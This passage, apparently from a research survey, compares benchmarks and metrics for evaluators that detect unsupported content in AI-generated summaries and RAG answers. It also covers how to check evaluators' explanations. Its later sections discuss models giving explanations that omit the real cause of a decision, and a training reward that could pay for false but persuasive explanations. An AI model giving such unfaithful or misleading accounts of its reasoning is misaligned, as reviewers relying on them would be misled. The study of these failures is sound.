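An evaluator might name the right type of error without locating it. To check for this, Bai and colleagues use strict accuracy on InFi-Check-FG. The evaluator gets credit only if it names the right type, attaches it to the faulty sentence and leaves the correct sentences unflagged.

Suppose the summary is "The trial enrolled 421 patients at nine hospitals. Researchers expect the drug to cut relapses," and "421" is a circumstance error. An evaluator that reports a circumstance error in the second sentence would get ordinary credit for the right type, but no strict credit. Strict accuracy checks the error's type and sentence but not which words are wrong, so an evaluator that objected to "nine" instead of "421" would get full credit.

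The table gives balanced accuracy (%) on InFi-Check-FG. The prompted models, which date from 2024 and 2025, had one worked example.

| Model | Right type | Right type and sentence |
|---|---|---|
| InFi-Checker, Qwen version | 92.3 | 87.7 |
| InFi-Checker, Llama version | 90.9 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o | 64.7 | 60.3 |
| o3 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.4 | 42.3 |

Every model lost between 4 and 7 points, so models that named the error type correctly usually found the right sentence too. Bai and colleagues also divide strict accuracy by ordinary accuracy for each error type and average the results. The average is 80% for GPT-4o and 95% for o3. But GPT-4o recognised no discourse-link errors, and counting that type as zero would explain the difference, since its average over the other six labels would be about 94%.

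GPT-5 scored low partly because it reported errors in 59% of the correct summaries. Yet it had the highest average macro-F1 of any model on the paper's six other benchmarks, which test only whether a text is supported (85.9%, against 83.7% for the Qwen version of InFi-Checker). The two kinds of test would therefore lead a builder to choose different models.

### RAGTruth

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is probably the best-known test for evaluators that mark spans. It collects 17,790 responses from six language models. Each model answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, described a restaurant or bar from structured data and customer reviews, and summarised news articles. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means giving a generator retrieved documents to work from.

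Two annotators independently marked the unsupported spans in each response. They labeled each one as either a conflict with the source or baseless information, and as either evident or subtle. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses and 78.8% on spans. A third person reviewed cases where they differed considerably.

The annotators counted a true but unsupported statement as an error, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when the data don't mention them. They gave these spans an extra label so that a tester with a more lenient rule can exclude them. Another extra label covers empty fields in the restaurant data, which some generators turned into a "no".

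Scoring is by character, so the choice of span boundaries matters a lot. In one example, the source recommends 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy for the best ultrasound pictures, and the annotated error in the response is the 58-character span "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". An evaluator that marked only "20 and 32", arguably the words to change, would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 16% and an F1 of 0.27.

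The test set has 2,700 responses. In 2024, GPT-4-turbo reached a span F1 of 28.3% on it with a prompt, and a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B reached 52.7%. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues (2026), SOPO had the best overall result, 63.3%. Its highest score was 66.0%, on the restaurant descriptions.

Scores for whole responses are higher, with an F1 of 84.8% for SOPO. But when most responses contain errors, an evaluator can score well without distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones. On the restaurant descriptions, GPT-4-turbo had an F1 of 78.3%, with 100% recall and 64.3% precision. An evaluator that flagged every description would do about as well, since 69% of those in the full dataset contain an error.

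The age of the generators is a bigger limitation. Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B, all from 2023, produced 93% of RAGTruth's 14,289 error spans, and GPT-4 produced 3%. A high score therefore mostly shows that an evaluator can find errors made by older, mostly small models, which may be easier to spot than those made by current models.

Even so, RAGTruth is a harder test than one made of inserted errors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares five detectors on four benchmarks. All five had an F1 above 0.8 on HaluEval, and a fine-tuned detector reached 0.996. On benchmarks of natural errors in RAG responses, including RAGTruth, none reached 0.7. SOPO's 84.8% shows that higher scores are possible, but the gap suggests that a detector's HaluEval score is weak evidence of how well it finds natural errors.

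The same paper tests the detectors on longer sources with a new benchmark, TRIVIA+. Their F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 lower on sources of more than 5,000 characters than on short ones. RAGTruth's sources are too short to reveal this drop, so anyone checking long contracts or trial protocols needs a separate test.

### Errors missing from the reference

If annotators overlook an error and an evaluator finds it, the finding counts as a false alarm, and there is no penalty for missing the error. This is a serious problem for RAGTruth. When two independent reviewers rechecked 408 of its responses to create RAGTruth++, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Such a large increase probably reflects a stricter definition of an error as well as earlier oversights.

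Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, then revised the labels for 2,675 responses, nearly the whole test set. They had a language model check every response, and two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 where its result differed from the original label. The revised dataset, RAGTruth-Enhance, has 1.68 times as many cases of unsupported content as the original.

The new labels change the scores a lot. On the original labels, LettuceDetect marks 52% to 54% of the wrong characters, depending on the version. The table compares its results on the new labels with those of RT4CHART, Yu and colleagues' evaluator, as character-level percentages.

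| Labels | LettuceDetect: precision / recall / F1 | RT4CHART: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth-Enhance | 72.7 / 29.4 / 41.9 | 39.9 / 58.6 / 47.5 |
| RAGTruth++ | 91.2 / 13.5 / 23.5 | 50.8 / 33.6 / 40.4 |

On RAGTruth++, nearly everything LettuceDetect flags is a real error, but it misses most of the errors. It was trained on RAGTruth's original training labels, so it may have learned to ignore the kinds of error the annotators overlooked. RAGTruth++ leaves out the restaurant descriptions, which accounts for some of the difference between the rows.

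The revised labels also have weaknesses. Yu and colleagues kept the original label wherever the language model agreed with it. They checked the labels on 70 of these responses and found over 98% correct, but an error that both the annotators and the model missed would usually go undetected. The researchers who settled the disputed labels also built one of the evaluators being tested, so they may have favoured it unintentionally.

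These findings also cast doubt on low precision scores. GPT-5 has a precision of 30.7% on the original RAGTruth labels, so about 69% of the characters it marks count as false alarms, but some of these may be real errors. If an evaluator flags 100 passages and 30 match the reference, its precision is 30%. If reviewers decide that 40 of the others also contain errors, its precision rises to 70%. A tester comparing evaluators should have people review a sample of false alarms from each one, because reviewing only one evaluator's false alarms would give it an unfair advantage.

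### Mu-SHROOM and disagreement between annotators

Sometimes there is no single correct span. Mu-SHROOM, a competition at the SemEval-2025 workshop, therefore uses the differences between annotators. It covers text from general-purpose language models in 14 languages, and 43 teams made 2,618 submissions.

The competition has two character-level measures. One is intersection over union, the number of characters marked in both the evaluator's output and the reference, divided by the number marked in either. For the drug-trial answer above, this is 3 ÷ 38, or 0.08. The other measures how well the evaluator's estimated probability that each character belongs to an error follows the share of annotators who marked that character. If all the annotators marked "cut relapses" but only a third included "the drug", a good evaluator would give the first phrase a higher probability.

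Mu-SHROOM's organisers found that annotators often disagreed about which spans to mark and that the amount of wrong content varied between languages. An average over all 14 languages could therefore hide poor results in one of them. Mu-SHROOM also tests evaluators that check text against a supplied document less directly than RAGTruth does, because it isn't built around such documents.

### FINAL

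Peisakhovsky and colleagues built FINAL, a benchmark that scores descriptions of errors, which avoids disagreements over where a span begins and ends. They started with 1,650 summaries from DeFacto, 1,150 with known errors and 500 supposedly correct. They dropped 64 that were almost entirely made up and turned DeFacto's notes on the rest into separate descriptions.

The researchers noticed that the notes left out many errors. They had a language model suggest more, telling it to include doubtful cases, and then accepted or rejected each suggestion themselves. This raised the number of known errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of the 500 summaries labelled correct, 128 contained at least one error.

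The reviewers removed 181 summaries because they couldn't decide whether some of the suggested errors were real. To check the process, two people separately annotated 150 examples and agreed on 88% (a kappa of 0.73). The finished benchmark has 1,405 summaries, 140 for development and 1,265 for testing. Peisakhovsky and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may still be missing from the annotations.

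The GPT-4o judge described earlier matches an evaluator's error descriptions to those in the reference. Suppose the reference for the drug-trial sentence describes two errors, the enrolment figure and the forecast stated as fact. The evaluator describes both, but also flags that the summary doesn't name the hospitals. Two of its three descriptions match, so precision is 2/3. Both reference errors are found, so recall is 1, and F1 is 0.80.

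About 80% of the summaries in FINAL contain errors, which makes the benchmark good for studying what evaluators find and miss. Its precision figures may not apply to a company whose generator is usually right, because the evaluator would have many more correct texts in which to raise false alarms.

### One prompt or several steps?

Peisakhovsky and colleagues used FINAL to compare three ways of finding errors with a general-purpose model. The simplest is end-to-end prompting, where the model reads both texts and lists all the errors. An atomic-fact pipeline has the model check the summary one short fact at a time. A classify-first method has the model judge whether the summary contains an error, and look for individual errors only if the answer is yes.

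The table gives results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did best, and the average F1 of all four models tested. The other three were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. All four versions date from 2024.

| Method | Claude recall | Claude precision | Claude F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End to end, instructions only | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| End to end, with worked examples | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
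| End to end, reasoning before answering | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Atomic facts | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Same model classifies first | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| TrueTeacher classifies first | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Perfect classifier first | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The best F1 for a usable method was 0.67. Asking Claude to reason before answering more than doubled its recall, a much bigger effect than any multi-step method had.

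Classifying summaries first made the models miss more errors, because any faulty summary that passed this step was never examined again. TrueTeacher, a model trained for yes-or-no checks, did less damage but didn't improve the average. Even a perfect classifier, simulated by using the correct labels, raised Claude's F1 only to 0.71, because it could remove false alarms on correct summaries but couldn't help find errors in faulty ones. The possible gain would be larger in a collection with more correct texts.

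Splitting responses into atomic facts did worse than a single prompt with reasoning for three of the four models, and slightly better for Llama. Yu and colleagues reached a different conclusion with RT4CHART, which also splits a response into short claims. It checks each claim against overlapping groups of 25 source sentences, then against the whole source. The second check helps when the evidence is spread out, such as when who can extend a free trial and for how long are in different sentences. RT4CHART then maps the unsupported claims back to the response.

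With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, RT4CHART had a span F1 of 40.4% on RAGTruth++. Using a single prompt to have the same model mark the erroneous spans gave only 8.1%. But the single prompt was nearly as good at deciding whether a response contained any error, with an F1 of 72.7% against RT4CHART's 77.6%. So with the single prompt, the model often detected that something was wrong but marked few of the right characters.

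The two results are compatible, because FINAL doesn't require exact spans and its four models are much larger than GPT-4o mini. A pipeline may be worth using when a small model has to mark positions in a long response, while a large model that writes descriptions may do better with one prompt. The choice of model also matters. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 inside RT4CHART raised the F1 for whole responses on RAGTruth++ from 77.6% to 88.7%, a larger gain than the pipeline itself had added. But the same change lowered F1 on RAGTruth-Enhance from 84.5% to 79.5%, because GLM-4.7 raised more false alarms.

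### What the models miss and what they flag by mistake

Peisakhovsky and colleagues read 150 missed errors from each model. For all four, the most common kind was a true addition that the source didn't support. In one example, the source says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary adds the asteroid's correct name, Ryugu.

To test whether models accept such additions because the additions match their existing knowledge, the researchers turned each one into a question and answer and measured the probability GPT-4o assigned to the answer being true. Most probabilities were close to 1. The researchers then replaced the true additions with false ones of the same kind, such as a different British city for the location of a protest. With this change, the evaluator caught 88.1% of errors it had previously missed.

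The source supported neither version, so an evaluator that relied only on the source should have treated them alike. The difference in how the models treated them is strong evidence that they were using their own knowledge. The exact figure is less certain, because a model might catch some errors it had missed just by trying again. Anyone repeating the experiment should also rerun the unchanged summaries and subtract the effect of a second try.

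Other missed errors involved material from the source. One summary says the spacecraft "will return" its samples, though it has already returned them. Another calls the research groundbreaking, a word the source uses for the mission. The second kind of error is hard to spot because each part of the statement appears somewhere in the source.

The researchers also read 100 false alarms from each model. Two kinds were especially common:

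- The model failed to make a simple deduction. If the notice says that 412 patients enrolled, an evaluator might reject "more than 400 patients" because the notice doesn't contain those words.
- The model flagged an omission, such as a summary leaving out the nine hospitals.

Less often, models overlooked information that was plainly in the source, objected to harmless rewording, or complained about statements that were in neither text.

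Peisakhovsky and colleagues published the study in July 2026, but its models are about two years older than current ones, so these failures may now be less common. A builder can check a newer model with a small test set. Fifty true additions that the source doesn't support, each with a false counterpart, would show whether the model still relies on facts from its training. Fifty correct summaries that leave out details or require a simple deduction would test for the two common false alarms.

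### What high precision and low recall mean in practice

The 2024 evaluation of GenAudit shows what detection scores mean for someone reading the output. Krishna and colleagues hired annotators to accept or reject GenAudit's edits to the eight language models' summaries of 90 documents and to look for errors it missed.

With 3.97% of the words wrong, a recall of 40.37% and a precision of 95.04%, the results for 1,000 words work out as follows:

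| | Words |
|---|---|
| Wrong | about 40 |
| Flagged by GenAudit | about 17 |
| Flagged and really wrong | about 16 |
| Wrong but missed | about 24 |

A reader can trust nearly all of GenAudit's flags but can't assume that unflagged text is correct. After someone fixes everything it flags, about 24 of the remaining words are still wrong, and these could come from a few long errors or many short ones.

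Recall also varied widely around the average, depending on the type of text and the generator. It was 55% on news articles, 44% on medical conversations and 23% on Reddit posts. Falcon-7B, the weakest generator, got 22% of its words wrong, and GenAudit found nearly half of them. GPT-3.5-turbo got 1.1% wrong, and GenAudit found 29% of those. In 1,000 words by GPT-3.5-turbo, GenAudit would find about 3 wrong words and miss about 8.

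The true recall may be even lower, because the annotators could count an error GenAudit missed only if they noticed it themselves, and the re-annotations of RAGTruth and DeFacto show how many errors people overlook. Overlooked errors could also make other evaluators look worse than they are. Krishna and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the same annotations, so if GPT-4 flagged a real error that both GenAudit and the annotators had missed, it would count as a false alarm.

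## Checking the explanation against the source document

An evaluator can flag the right words and still give a false reason for flagging them. Suppose it flags "the drug cut relapses" in the drug-trial sentence and explains, "The source says relapses rose." The notice contains only a forecast and no results, so the flag is right but the explanation is false. A test of detection would count this answer as fully correct. But an editor who believed the explanation might change the sentence to "relapses rose", which is further from the notice than the original error.

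### Three ways an explanation can be good

An explanation can represent the source correctly, justify the verdict, or accurately describe how the model reached it. The table shows whether each of three possible explanations of the same flag meets the first two criteria.

| Explanation | True of the source? | Sufficient for the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| "The source says relapses rose." | No | Yes, if it were true |
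| "The trial took place at nine hospitals." | Yes | No |
| "The source reports only what researchers expect." | Yes | Yes |

Reading the explanation is not enough to answer the third question. The model might write that the notice reports only an expectation, when it flagged the claim because claims of success were usually wrong in its training data. This doesn't affect a reviewer checking this one sentence, since the stated reason is true and easy to confirm. But the same model could later flag a claim of success that the source supports. The first two questions therefore matter to everyone who reads the explanation, while the third matters mostly to people who want to predict where the evaluator will fail.

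Researchers call the third property the faithfulness of a self-explanation, meaning faithfulness to the model's own decision rather than to a source document. They call an explanation plausible if it merely sounds right.

### Five checks, in order

A tester should first confirm that any quoted evidence appears in the source. A program can do this by searching for the quotation, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation. If the explanation quotes "relapses rose by a tenth" and the source doesn't contain those words, the tester can stop there.

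The second check is whether the evidence bears on the flagged words. "The trial enrolled 412 patients at nine hospitals" is in the notice but has nothing to do with relapses. A simple way to check is to show someone only the cited sentence and the flagged words, and ask whether they can use the sentence to judge if the flagged words are correct.

Readers can't check the explanation of an invented detail against a cited sentence, because there is no sentence to cite. Si and colleagues give an example in which a claim mentions the Lanham Act, a US law that the document never names. FaithLens's explanation lists laws that the document does name, such as the Truth in Lending Act, and states that the Lanham Act isn't among them. The list gives readers some context, but they still have to search the document for "Lanham" to confirm that it doesn't appear.

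Third, the tester should split the explanation into separate statements and check each one. "The source says relapses rose, but the summary says they fell" contains a false statement about the source and a true one about the summary. Both kinds need checking because models make mistakes about summaries too.

A model used for this third check finds some faults more reliably than others. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models could spot faults in chains of reasoning, and missing premises were the hardest to find. The checking model caught 31% of them with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt based on a list of error types. With both prompts, it raised false alarms on 20% of the sound chains. Asking specifically about omissions raised the detection rate to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. A tester should therefore list the possible faults in the prompt and include some sound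 explanations to measure false alarms.

The fourth check compares the explanation with a reason that a person wrote. This catches explanations that are true but concern the wrong part of the text. The human reason may need checking as well. In one DeFacto example that Peisakhovsky and colleagues corrected, 89 of 157 school closures in Wales were in rural areas, and the summary gave the share as "almost half". The annotator rightly objected to "almost half", but also objected to "over the past decade", which the source supports.

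Finally, the tester should change the source so that the flagged claim becomes true and rerun the evaluator. The table shows what should happen to each flag in the drug-trial sentence.

| Change to the notice | Flag on "421" | Flag on "the drug cut relapses" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays | Stays |
| "Researchers expect the drug to cut relapses" becomes "Researchers found that the drug cut relapses" | Stays | Disappears |
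| "412" becomes "421" | Disappears | Stays |
| New sentence: "The trial's office is in Leeds" | Stays | Stays |

If the relapse flag stays after the second change, the evaluator was relying on something other than the notice, perhaps information about the drug from its training data. The last row is a control. If an irrelevant sentence also makes flags disappear, the verdicts are unstable and the other rows mean little. Models can give different answers to the same input, so each version needs several runs.

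Changing the source can't replace the third check. Suppose the evaluator cites the notice's second sentence and explains, "The source says relapses rose." The sentence exists and concerns relapses, so the explanation passes the first two checks. It may also pass the last one, because the flag could disappear once the notice is changed to report that the drug worked. That would show that the verdict depends on the sentence, but not that the explanation describes the sentence correctly.

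### SummExecEdit

If every error in a benchmark comes with a correct explanation, an evaluator's explanation can be compared with it automatically. For *SummExecEdit*, Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) had language models write errors and explanations together. The model receives a document and a correct summary, chooses some words in the summary, supplies replacements, and explains in one or two sentences why the new version conflicts with the document. A program can then make the replacement, so the rest of the summary stays the same. The researchers call this an executable edit.

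The instructions ruled out easy changes, such as swapping a number, date or name, using an antonym, or adding "not". Changing "412" to "421" would not qualify, but restating the forecast about relapses as a fact probably would.

Thorat and colleagues compared this method with asking a model to rewrite the whole summary with a small error in it. Two of the researchers checked whether each edit was limited to one element, made the summary wrong, was hard to spot and had a good explanation. The table shows the percentage of edits that passed all four checks.

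| Model writing the error | Executable edits | Whole rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.6 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44.4 | 20.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.4 | 12.0 |

The format may not account for the whole difference, because only the prompt for executable edits referred to examples of good error types.

The full benchmark uses edits by Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo in ten domains, including news, podcasts and sales calls. GPT-4 Turbo filtered out any remaining edits that changed numbers or dates or used antonyms. This left 2,121 faulty summaries, which the researchers combined with 2,120 correct ones from an earlier benchmark.

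Some of the "faulty" summaries may be accurate. In the first experiment, 6% to 8% of these two models' otherwise well-controlled edits didn't make the summary wrong, and Thorat and colleagues don't describe filtering out such cases in the full benchmark.

Each tested model had to decide whether a summary was consistent with its document and, if not, explain why. GPT-4o graded the explanations as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0), using the stored explanation as a reference. The joint score counts a missed error as zero:

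joint score = average, over all faulty summaries, of detection (1 or 0) × explanation grade

The table shows six of the 22 models, all from 2025 or earlier. In the last column, the prompt told the model that the summary contained an error, so it only had to explain it.

| Model | Errors detected | Explanation score, detected errors | Joint score | Explanation score when told of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
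| Claude 3 Opus | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.49 |

Claude 3 Opus had the best joint score of all 22 models. Telling the models about the error didn't solve the problem, since GPT-4 Turbo scored highest in that condition with only 0.71.

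Llama 3.1 8B detected the most errors, but its overall detection accuracy was only 54%, which means it also flagged about 80% of the correct summaries. Most of its explanations were wrong, and the joint score reflects this. But the joint score covers only faulty summaries, so it doesn't penalize false alarms, and a tester still needs to report precision alongside it.

Thorat and colleagues also read 350 explanations that were wrong or only partly right and sorted them by the first fault they found. The examples below are invented. In them, the claim about relapses is the only error in the drug-trial summary.

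| Fault | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blames an unrelated part of the text | 45.4% | "The number of hospitals is wrong." |
| Adds something irrelevant to a correct reason | 28.9% | "The source gives only a forecast, and drug trials often fail." |
| Objects to a missing detail | 15.4% | "The summary does not name the hospitals." |
| Is vague or incomplete | 10.3% | "The claim about relapses is inaccurate." |

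The largest group is the most worrying because these answers would get full credit on a yes-or-no test. The researchers also noticed that different models often made similar mistakes about the same summary, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

Subtle errors may be especially hard to explain. *KEA Explain* (2025) compared explanations of errors in 20 news summaries with the original articles. The explanations got worse as the errors became less serious, and detail dropped the most. The sample is small, but the pattern is a concern because reviewers need the most help with errors that are hard to see.

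*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, notes that the field has no standard benchmark for explanations. Two newer tests examine reasons as well as verdicts, though they use questions and answers instead of summaries and documents. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) gives an LLM judge one correct answer and one with a planted error. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, checks whether the judge's rationale identifies that error. The judge gets no credit for saying only that one answer is more accurate, or for pointing to a different error.

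In a test from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), one model writes a correct answer with a deliberately false explanation, and an evaluator must detect the false reasoning. In one example, the correct answer, 4, comes with an explanation that two and two make five. Developers could adapt this test to document checking by pairing correct error flags with false reasons, such as "The source says relapses rose."

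### Explanations of the errors an evaluator found

Suppose a benchmark has 100 errors. Evaluator A locates 60 and correctly explains 54 of those, while evaluator B locates 90 and correctly explains 72.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct explanations as a share of located errors | 54 of 60 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Correct explanations as a share of all errors | 54 of 100 (54%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

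A scores higher when only the errors each evaluator located count, but B produces 18 more correct explanations. The errors A located were probably easier than the 40 it missed, so its 90% is a poor estimate of how well it would explain the rest.

Gemini 2.0 Flash's results on SummExecEdit show the same effect. It had the highest explanation score of any model, 0.89, on the 43% of errors it detected. When the prompt stated that every summary had an error, its explanation score fell to 0.65.

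In the main check of InFi-Checker's explanations, Bai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro Preview judge parts of each report, but only where InFi-Checker had already named the right error type and sentence. Gemini found the evidence wrong in 4.87% of these cases for the Llama version and 4.73% for the Qwen version. The last column below is the share of correct evidence multiplied by the share of texts that each model classified and located correctly.

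| Model | Wrong evidence | Right type and sentence | Right evidence as well (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InFi-Checker, Qwen version | 4.73% | 87.7% | 84% |
| InFi-Checker, Llama version | 4.87% | 85.5% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 5.09% | 60.3% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.26% | 52.3% | 50% |
| o3 | 7.50% | 56.8% | 53% |

The estimates are rough because the third column is a balanced accuracy that also includes texts without errors. Even so, InFi-Checker and GPT-4o look almost equal in the second column but are more than 20 points apart in the last.

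Small differences in the second column mean little. InFi-Check-FG has only 267 faulty texts, so one percentage point is at most three cases. Llama's rate without fine-tuning, 23.53%, could come from just 4 failures in 17 cases.

The judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, is fairly independent because it didn't help make the data and wasn't one of the models compared. But older Gemini models voted on whether the evidence was sufficient when Bai and colleagues built the dataset, so the judge may apply a similar standard of sufficiency to those models.

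More seriously, the judge checked the evidence and the correction but not the written justification. InFi-Checker could quote the right sentence from the notice, wrongly add "The source says relapses rose", and still pass. The low error rates are therefore grounds for trusting the evidence sentences, at least for errors the model has already located, but not the justifications.

### What FaithLens's ratings measure

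Si and colleagues tested the written explanations by having GPT-4.1 rate them from 1 to 5 on three criteria, then converted the ratings to percentages. They repeated the test with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| Model | Readability | Helpfulness | Informativeness | Average | Average from GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 86.1 | 94.4 | 92.0 |
| o3 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 85.2 | 93.5 | 91.9 |
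| FaithLens | 92.4 | 93.4 | 85.4 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 84.8 | 73.0 | 84.1 | 82.4 |

FaithLens did well for a model with 8 billion parameters, but none of the three criteria measures whether the explanation is true. Readability is about clarity and order, and helpfulness is about whether a user can see why the model reached its verdict. Informativeness ratings favor detail, even beyond what the verdict needs. The judge receives the document and could lower the rating of a false statement, but its prompt has no instruction to look for any. "The source says relapses rose" is clear and leads straight to the verdict, so even if it is false, it could get high ratings for at least readability and helpfulness.

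The judge's prompt also states that the verdict was correct, and the test covers only correct verdicts. The ratings therefore leave out explanations of wrong verdicts, which are often the most dangerous because they can persuade a reviewer to accept the mistake. Each model's average also comes from a different set of cases.

Si and colleagues suggest that judges rate their own writing as more readable, since GPT-4.1's readability score dropped from 99.8 to 95.3 when GPT-5-mini replaced it as the judge. This is weak evidence, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score dropped by 5.0 points, slightly more than GPT-4.1's. GPT-5-mini may just be a stricter judge of readability.

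Three students also compared FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 examples. They preferred FaithLens for informativeness in 47% of cases and GPT-4o in 12%, with the rest tied. FaithLens also led on helpfulness, 43% to 13%, while GPT-4o led on readability, 23% to 15%. This supports the judge's assessment that FaithLens gives more useful detail than GPT-4o, but the students used the same three criteria as the judge, so they weren't asked to check the facts either.

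### Could a false explanation guide the weaker model?

FaithLens's training also rewarded explanations that led a weaker model, the novice, to the correct verdict. Suppose the claim is that a drug cut relapses, and the correct verdict is to reject it. If FaithLens's explanation states, "The source says relapses rose," and the novice accepts this, the novice will reject the claim and FaithLens will receive the reward.

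The design partly addresses this problem, because the novice also sees the document and can find that the notice never mentions a rise. But a correct reading of the notice gives the same verdict, so FaithLens still gets the point. The document is a better safeguard against explanations that argue for the wrong verdict.

Rewarding explanations that help a novice reach the right verdict may still discourage false ones to some extent. An explanation that contradicts the document could confuse the novice and lead to more wrong verdicts than a true one would. True explanations would then earn more reward over many training examples. Si and colleagues don't measure how strong this effect is.

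The explanation score fell from 90.4 to 86.5 when a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, played the novice. The researchers suggest this happened because a strong model can ignore a bad explanation and still get the answer right, so bad explanations earn rewards.

Weaker models don't always check what they read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined how judges reached their verdicts after reading arguments from other models. One judge, gpt-oss, worked through the problem when it had no consensus to rely on. It took shortcuts when it could see opening arguments from both a proposer and a critic, even when its verdict was correct. A weaker model's correct verdict doesn't show whether it checked the explanation or just accepted it.

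*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) offers a stricter test of usefulness. It measures whether a justification helps readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones, giving balanced weight to both. It also accounts for what readers thought before seeing the justification. Persuasiveness alone can't earn a model a good score, because the score falls when readers accept its wrong answers. Existing models did poorly with both human and LLM readers, and neither larger models nor clearer wording consistently helped. A similar test of FaithLens would include its wrong verdicts and measure whether reviewers could spot them from the explanations.

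### How far to trust a judge model

All of these tests depend on a model or a person recognising a bad explanation. Thorat and colleagues measured how well four models could do this when given different information. The table shows how closely each model's grades correlated with the researchers' own, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the judge saw besides the explanation | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
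|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document and faulty summary | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Original summary and faulty summary | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Both summaries and the reference explanation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Reference explanation only | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The correlation between the two human graders was 0.89, so GPT-4o came close to human agreement when it had the reference explanation. It did much worse with only the document and the faulty summary, which is all a company usually has when it checks new text. Newer judges may narrow this gap, but a good result on a benchmark with reference explanations doesn't show that a judge will work without them.

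A reference can also make a judge too strict. One of the researchers graded explanations from 14 of the models, up to 40 per model for each prompt, and gave every model a higher average than the GPT-4o judge did on the full benchmark. When the prompt mentioned an error, Claude 3 Opus got 0.88 from the researcher and 0.68 from the judge. The human sample may have been easier, or the judge may have marked down good explanations that were worded differently from the reference.

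Without a reference, a judge can have the opposite problem and give most responses top marks. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), an LLM judge gave the top mark for evidence to 93.1% of responses and for justification to 79.3%, so its scores barely distinguish good responses from bad ones.

A correct verdict may also make a judge less critical. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports that models checking a chain of reasoning tend to confirm its answer. They sometimes miss a flaw completely, and sometimes notice something odd but invent a justification for it. This is a particular concern for FaithLens's ratings because the prompt begins by stating that the verdict was right.

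A builder can measure how often the judge accepts false reasons. For each of 50 correct flags, someone writes one true reason and one false reason of similar length and style. The judge then grades all 100 without labels showing which are true. If it passes 45 of the true reasons and 20 of the false ones, its grades are too lenient to use alone, and its prompt needs an explicit instruction to check each statement against the source.

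### Whether the model gives its real reason

An explanation can pass all of these checks and still omit what changed the model's verdict. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, look for unstated reasons by making a small change to the input. In their example, a model has to say why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. Adding the word "secretly" changes its answer to "to take credit". Only that word is different, so it must have caused the switch, and the new explanation should mention it.

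The score is the correlation between whether the added words changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned them. Suppose a tester makes 100 additions and 50 of them change the model's decision. The explanations mention the added words in 40 of those cases, and also in 10 of the 50 cases where the words made no difference:

score = (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) ÷ √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 0.6

A model that always mentioned the added words would score 0, as would one that never did.

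Cheah and colleagues tried adding either a random word or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They first fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models to answer yes or no when asked whether an addition had changed their decision. For random words, the correlation between the models' answers and the truth rose from about 0 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when the models had to explain their decisions, they still failed to mention the words that had influenced them.

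The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding explanations that mentioned the added words when those words had changed the decision and omitted them when they had not. This worked better, with explanation scores for random words reaching 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For hints, the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607, but it gives the same two numbers for the yes-or-no training, so one pair may be a copying mistake.

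The skill transferred to new datasets but hardly at all to new kinds of influence. Llama scored only 0.18 on hints after training on random words, and training on hints didn't help with random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A model that has learned to report one kind of influence may therefore still fail to report others.

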